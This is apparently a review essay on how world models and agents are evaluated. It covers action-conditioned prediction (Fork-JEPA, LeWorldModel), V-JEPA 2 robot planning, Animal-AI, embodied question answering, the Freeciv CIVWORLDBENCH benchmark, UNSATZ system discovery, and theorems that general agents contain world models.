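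Unfamiliar positions and long games were separate problems. At the largest size, Gated DeltaNet came second of four networks on the shortened random games, with 98.7%, but last on the full-length ones, with 61.2%. On human games, it scored almost the same as the others.

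## Do the scores say anything about agents that act?

An agent that acts has to predict what would happen if it did one thing or another. Most video tests only check whether a model can predict or judge what did happen. These abilities can come apart even in a very simple world. Suppose an object at position s receives a push a, and its next position is s + 0.5a. Suppose also that whoever made the training recordings always pushed with a = −s, so the next position in every recording is 0.5s. Three models fit these recordings perfectly:

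| Model of the next position | Prediction for s = 4, a = −4 (as recorded) | Prediction for s = 4, a = 0 (never recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| s + 0.5a (correct) | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5s (pushes have no effect) | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5s + a | 2 | 6 |

More recordings of the same behaviour can't distinguish these models, but only the first would reliably help an agent choose a push. *Two Actions from One State* proves a general version of this for worlds that are approximately linear around each state. Its solution, Fork-JEPA, is a model trained on the difference between the outcomes of two different actions, with the simulator returned to the same state before each. In the example, that difference is 0.5 times the difference between the pushes, whatever the value of s.

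### Teleports and colour changes

Fork-JEPA is based on a small model that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues introduced in *LeWorldModel* (2026). That model has 15 million parameters and was trained to predict the next internal representation from the current one and an action. To plan, both models simulate many sequences of actions and choose the one whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal. The tests use three simulated tasks: moving a dot through a door into another room (TwoRoom), pushing a T-shaped block into place (PushT), and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube).

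Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel's surprise by making an object suddenly change colour or teleport to a random place. Teleporting raised the prediction error significantly in all three tasks, while the increase for colour changes was smaller and not significant. When *Two Actions from One State* ran a similar test with 100 events per task, the difference was much less clear in TwoRoom:

| Average error in TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | Fork-JEPA |
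|---|---|---|
| Normal movement | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| Colour change | 1.55 | 0.43 |
| Teleport | 2.06 | 3.20 |
| Teleport divided by colour change | 1.3 | 7.5 |

Teleporting raised LeWorldModel's error to 30 times its normal level, but a colour change raised it to 23 times normal, so the model may have been reacting mostly to the sudden change in the picture. The ratio of the two errors shows how similar the reactions were. It also makes the models easier to compare, because each model's error is in its own units, which cancel out in the ratio.

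The ratio can still be misleading, because a model completely insensitive to colour would have a very high ratio even if it had learned little about movement. The ratio also depends on how noticeable the colour change is and how far the object jumps.

Fork-JEPA had both a higher ratio and a higher planning success rate in every task:

| Task | Ratio, LeWorldModel | Ratio, Fork-JEPA | Goals reached, LeWorldModel | Goals reached, Fork-JEPA |
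|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 1.3 | 7.5 | 86% | 100% |
| PushT | 2.5 | 3.4 | 92% | 94% |
| Cube | 1.9 | 3.0 | 66% | 80% |

Two models are too few to show that the ratio predicts success. Fork-JEPA also has a second new training task, reconstructing the previous state from the next one. With that task but without paired actions, the model still reached every goal in TwoRoom.

Other comparisons suggest that a model's surprise poorly predicts how well it plans. Maes and colleagues tested DINO-WM, which uses a separately trained image encoder. Its error did not rise significantly for either change in Cube, yet it planned slightly better there than LeWorldModel. In TwoRoom, LeWorldModel's error rose after teleports, but it planned worse than DINO-WM.

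Probe scores can mislead in the same way. *Two Actions from One State* also describes a world with four invisible zones, where the effect of a push depends on the zone. A probe could identify the current zone from a model called LpWM with 96.6% accuracy, and from Fork-JEPA with 88.4%. But LpWM reached only 41% of goals in another zone, compared with 68% for Fork-JEPA. To plan well, a model has to predict what each push will do in a zone as well as identify the zone.

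### A robot arm that plans with V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 scored only slightly above chance on IntPhys 2, but a version of it, V-JEPA 2-AC, can plan a robot's movements. This version required less than 62 hours of additional training on robot video, with no rewards or task-specific training, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports its performance on robot arms in two laboratories. For each task, it received pictures of the goal and chose actions as the arm moved.

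| Task | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding the object | 75% | 75% |
| Pick up the object and place it elsewhere | 80% | 65% |

When no object was involved, the arm also reached a target position every time. Each laboratory's success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts at each task, so the differences between tasks are uncertain. In the last task, people supplied three pictures of intermediate goals, including one of the arm holding the object, so the model didn't have to work out the main steps itself.

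These results are consistent with the low IntPhys 2 score. The additional training taught the model the effects of actions, which V-JEPA 2 hadn't learned from video alone. The arm also receives new images as it moves, so it can correct a poor prediction at the next step. IntPhys 2 always involves hidden objects, which V-JEPA 2 quickly loses track of. That weakness matters little if the cup stays in view.

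Success with the arm is therefore weak evidence of object permanence, and a low IntPhys 2 score is weak evidence that a model can't support useful actions. A more direct comparison would have the arm retrieve a cup after someone had covered it with one of two identical boxes and then swapped the boxes, because an image of the current scene wouldn't show which box hid the cup.

### Searching for hidden rewards

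Animal-AI is a 3D simulation that already uses agents' actions to test how they handle hidden objects. According to *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), which studies language models in this environment, Animal-AI began as a 2019 competition in which more than 60 entrants submitted agents to solve unseen tasks inspired by research on animals. In every task, the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible.

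*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes 900 test configurations across ten levels. On one level, the lights go out at intervals. Another tests object permanence and working memory by hiding objects that matter to the agent's reward behind other objects. The environment also includes agents that act at random, which provide a chance level, and agents that follow hand-written rules, which can show how far a simple heuristic gets.

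That second comparison is important because an agent can search in the right place without remembering the object. It might just walk towards the last place where it saw food. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) addresses this by testing its method on 30 artificial agents of four types. These include "fraudster" agents, which behave as if they had object permanence without having it, and "Achilles heel" agents, which have it but are weak in some other ability. A total score could easily rank a fraudster above an agent that remembers the object but steers badly.

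### Long walks and embodied questions

In embodied question answering, a system answers questions about what an agent saw as it moved through a place. In *Evaluating World Models in Embodied Question Answering*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Thompson (2026) independently varied four features of simulated walks: the number of objects, the number of duplicates, the path length and the change in viewpoint. Leading multimodal models scored much lower as the walks became harder, while people's scores stayed nearly perfect.

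Thompson also examined how much state tracking the questions require. A system can answer "What colour was the front door?" from the right frame alone, but to answer "Which room is the trolley in now?" it may have to follow the trolley through several moves. Thompson found that prominent benchmarks mostly contain questions of the first kind, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model could keep track of a changing building.

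Thompson built Campus-Bench to compare the two kinds of question directly, asking both about the same three recordings, each several hours long. A leading long-context model did well when it only had to select observations but very badly when it had to update a state over time. It did far better at updating when it kept a written memory of places and objects as it went. Thompson concludes that models struggle to maintain a state internally. The memory may also have helped by making hours of video easier to search, although the model could already find single observations well.

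### Advice for a strategy game

*Two Actions from One State* tests actions in small simulated worlds. A much larger test comes from Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, who used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations expand, trade and fight. They saved 1,900 decision points from 475 games and asked language models three kinds of question:

- forecasts, such as how large a civilization's army will be
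- hidden states, such as which civilization is the most aggressive or how often disasters occur
- interventions, such as what will happen after someone changes a civilization's treasury

The game's internal records provide the right answers about hidden states. For interventions, the researchers edited a saved game, continued it, and compared the result with an unedited copy. They also made placebo edits that should have little or no effect. Several personality traits had almost no influence in the original game, so the researchers first changed the game's code to make them matter. Otherwise, the models would have had no evidence from which to infer the traits.

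Models that forecast well did not always answer well about hidden states. GLM-5.3 made the best forecasts of quantities, getting 53% of the way from a simple trend forecast to the estimated ceiling, but it did slightly worse than guessing when it ranked civilizations by their traits. GPT-5.6 Sol got 39% of the way on quantities and 34% on traits.

Most models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but all eleven did badly on its size. If d is the true change and d̂ the predicted one, the score for size is

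C = 1 − (sum of |d̂ − d|) / (sum of |d|)

A model that always predicts no change gets a score, C, of 0. If the true change is +10 and a model predicts +25, it has the direction right, but its C is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. All eleven models scored below 0 in the main setting, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b. They generally changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real edit. A reference system with a manual of the game's rules and extra tools scored +0.13, so better forecasts are possible from the available observations.

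Li and colleagues then tested whether models give useful advice. The same agent, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, played every game, advised by one of four models, including itself. The gain in the table is how much better the game went over 20 turns than when the agent only reviewed its own plan. The percentages show how much of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling each adviser covered on the benchmark.

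| Adviser | Gain in game score | Hidden states | Forecasts | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.40 | 26.0% | 29.7% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.28 | 19.7% | 33.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +0.19 | 12.3% | 24.1% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | −0.66 | 2.8% | 36.6% | 26.7% |

Kimi K3 made the best forecasts of the four models but gave the least useful advice. Ranking the models by hidden-state score gives the same order as ranking them by the gains from their advice. This is the most direct evidence here that a hidden-state score can predict usefulness to an agent, but it rests on only four models. Even if the scores were unrelated to the gains, at least one of the three benchmark columns would match the order about one time in eight. Li and colleagues also attribute the gains to the ability to predict interventions, but the model that gave the most useful advice had the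 lowest overall score for interventions.

The result may also depend on how long the game lasts. In a separate test over 150 turns, agents with Kimi K3's advice scored higher on average than agents with no adviser.

### When revealing the hidden states barely helps

A low score on a test with hidden states may have little to do with the hidden states. In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked language-model agents to discover how simulated systems work. In one system, two populations compete for two food sources that the agent can't observe directly. The agent runs experiments within a limited budget and writes a small program to describe the system, including any hidden states. A separate tool estimates the numbers in the program. The final program must predict the results of new experiments, such as much longer runs and interventions that weren't available to the agent.

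GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models each solved between 17 and 24. On deterministic systems that change over time, the nine agents together solved 71% of attempts when there were no hidden states, but only 23% when there were. These percentages exclude networks, in which every node is measured.

Ji and colleagues tested whether inferring hidden states is the main difficulty by giving four agents 18 of the systems again with every hidden state recorded.

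| Systems, same four agents | Attempts solved |
|---|---|
| With hidden states | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| The same systems with those states revealed | 17 of 72 (24%) |
| Systems that never had hidden states | 45 of 60 (75%) |

Revealing the states closed only about a fifth of the gap between the first row and the last, so the systems with hidden states must also have been harder in other ways, such as having more complicated equations.

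Knowing how many hidden states a system has did not help much either. Agents could request a measurement that revealed whether another hidden state existed. On these 18 systems, final programs with the right number of hidden states succeeded in 8 of 69 cases (12%), and the others in 11 of 93 (also 12%). In the ball example's terms, the agents could often find out what belonged in s_t but failed to write down T.

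Predicting correctly doesn't require the right hidden states. Of the 230 final programs that passed the tests in the main experiments, 25 had a different number of hidden states from the real system.

A good fit to familiar data also does not guarantee good predictions. When DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised one program, the program's error on the purchased experiments fell by 76%, but its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. The revised program let a population grow without limit under conditions the agent had never tried.

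### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by looking and reacting, without storing a representation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a limit to this in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent is good enough at a wide range of many-step goals, we can recover an approximate version of T from its choices alone.

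The proof works by making the agent choose between two bets. Suppose a robot can push a ball at a hole, and each push succeeds with a probability p that we want to know. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a red button first, then succeed with at most k of the next ten pushes
- press a blue button first, then succeed with more than k of them

If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 38%, and of at most three, 65%. An ideal agent therefore presses blue when k is 2 and red when k is 3. This switch shows that p is about 3/10. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives an estimate of all of T.

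Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. The agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n sub-goals must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its world. Richens and colleagues show that agents pursuing only immediate outcomes need not contain any such information, by constructing one that is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

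The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, provided δ is below 1/2.

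This extension guarantees that the agent has information about T, but not that it keeps a record of the current state s_t, which is what a test with a ball behind a screen is meant to detect. In the proof, an agent that observes nothing can still be optimal by choosing the right button and then moving at random until the required events happen. It has to know which bet is better, but it doesn't need to know where it is or whether it has achieved the goal. Cifuentes also points out that the guarantee fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, and that it might fail if the agent had to act quickly.

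Even without hidden states, the theorem doesn't show how an agent works internally. It depends only on the agent's choices, so a table listing the right action for every history and goal would also count as containing a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition is stricter because it requires a simple function that reads the state from the network's internal representation. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

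The theorem is also hard to apply to a benchmark score. A score is usually an average over selected tasks, while δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent on every goal in a large set. Assuming such a limit for every goal may be stronger than necessary in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered T with a low average error when the agents did well on average at long goals. V-JEPA 2-AC's success with cups and boxes covers far fewer goals, and mostly short ones.

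Rare events also make it hard to link the theorem to violation-of-expectation tests. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001 and n is 51, the theorem allows an error of about 0.006 even with δ = 0, so the estimate could be zero. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's competence standard without its choices showing whether an event is impossible or only very unlikely.
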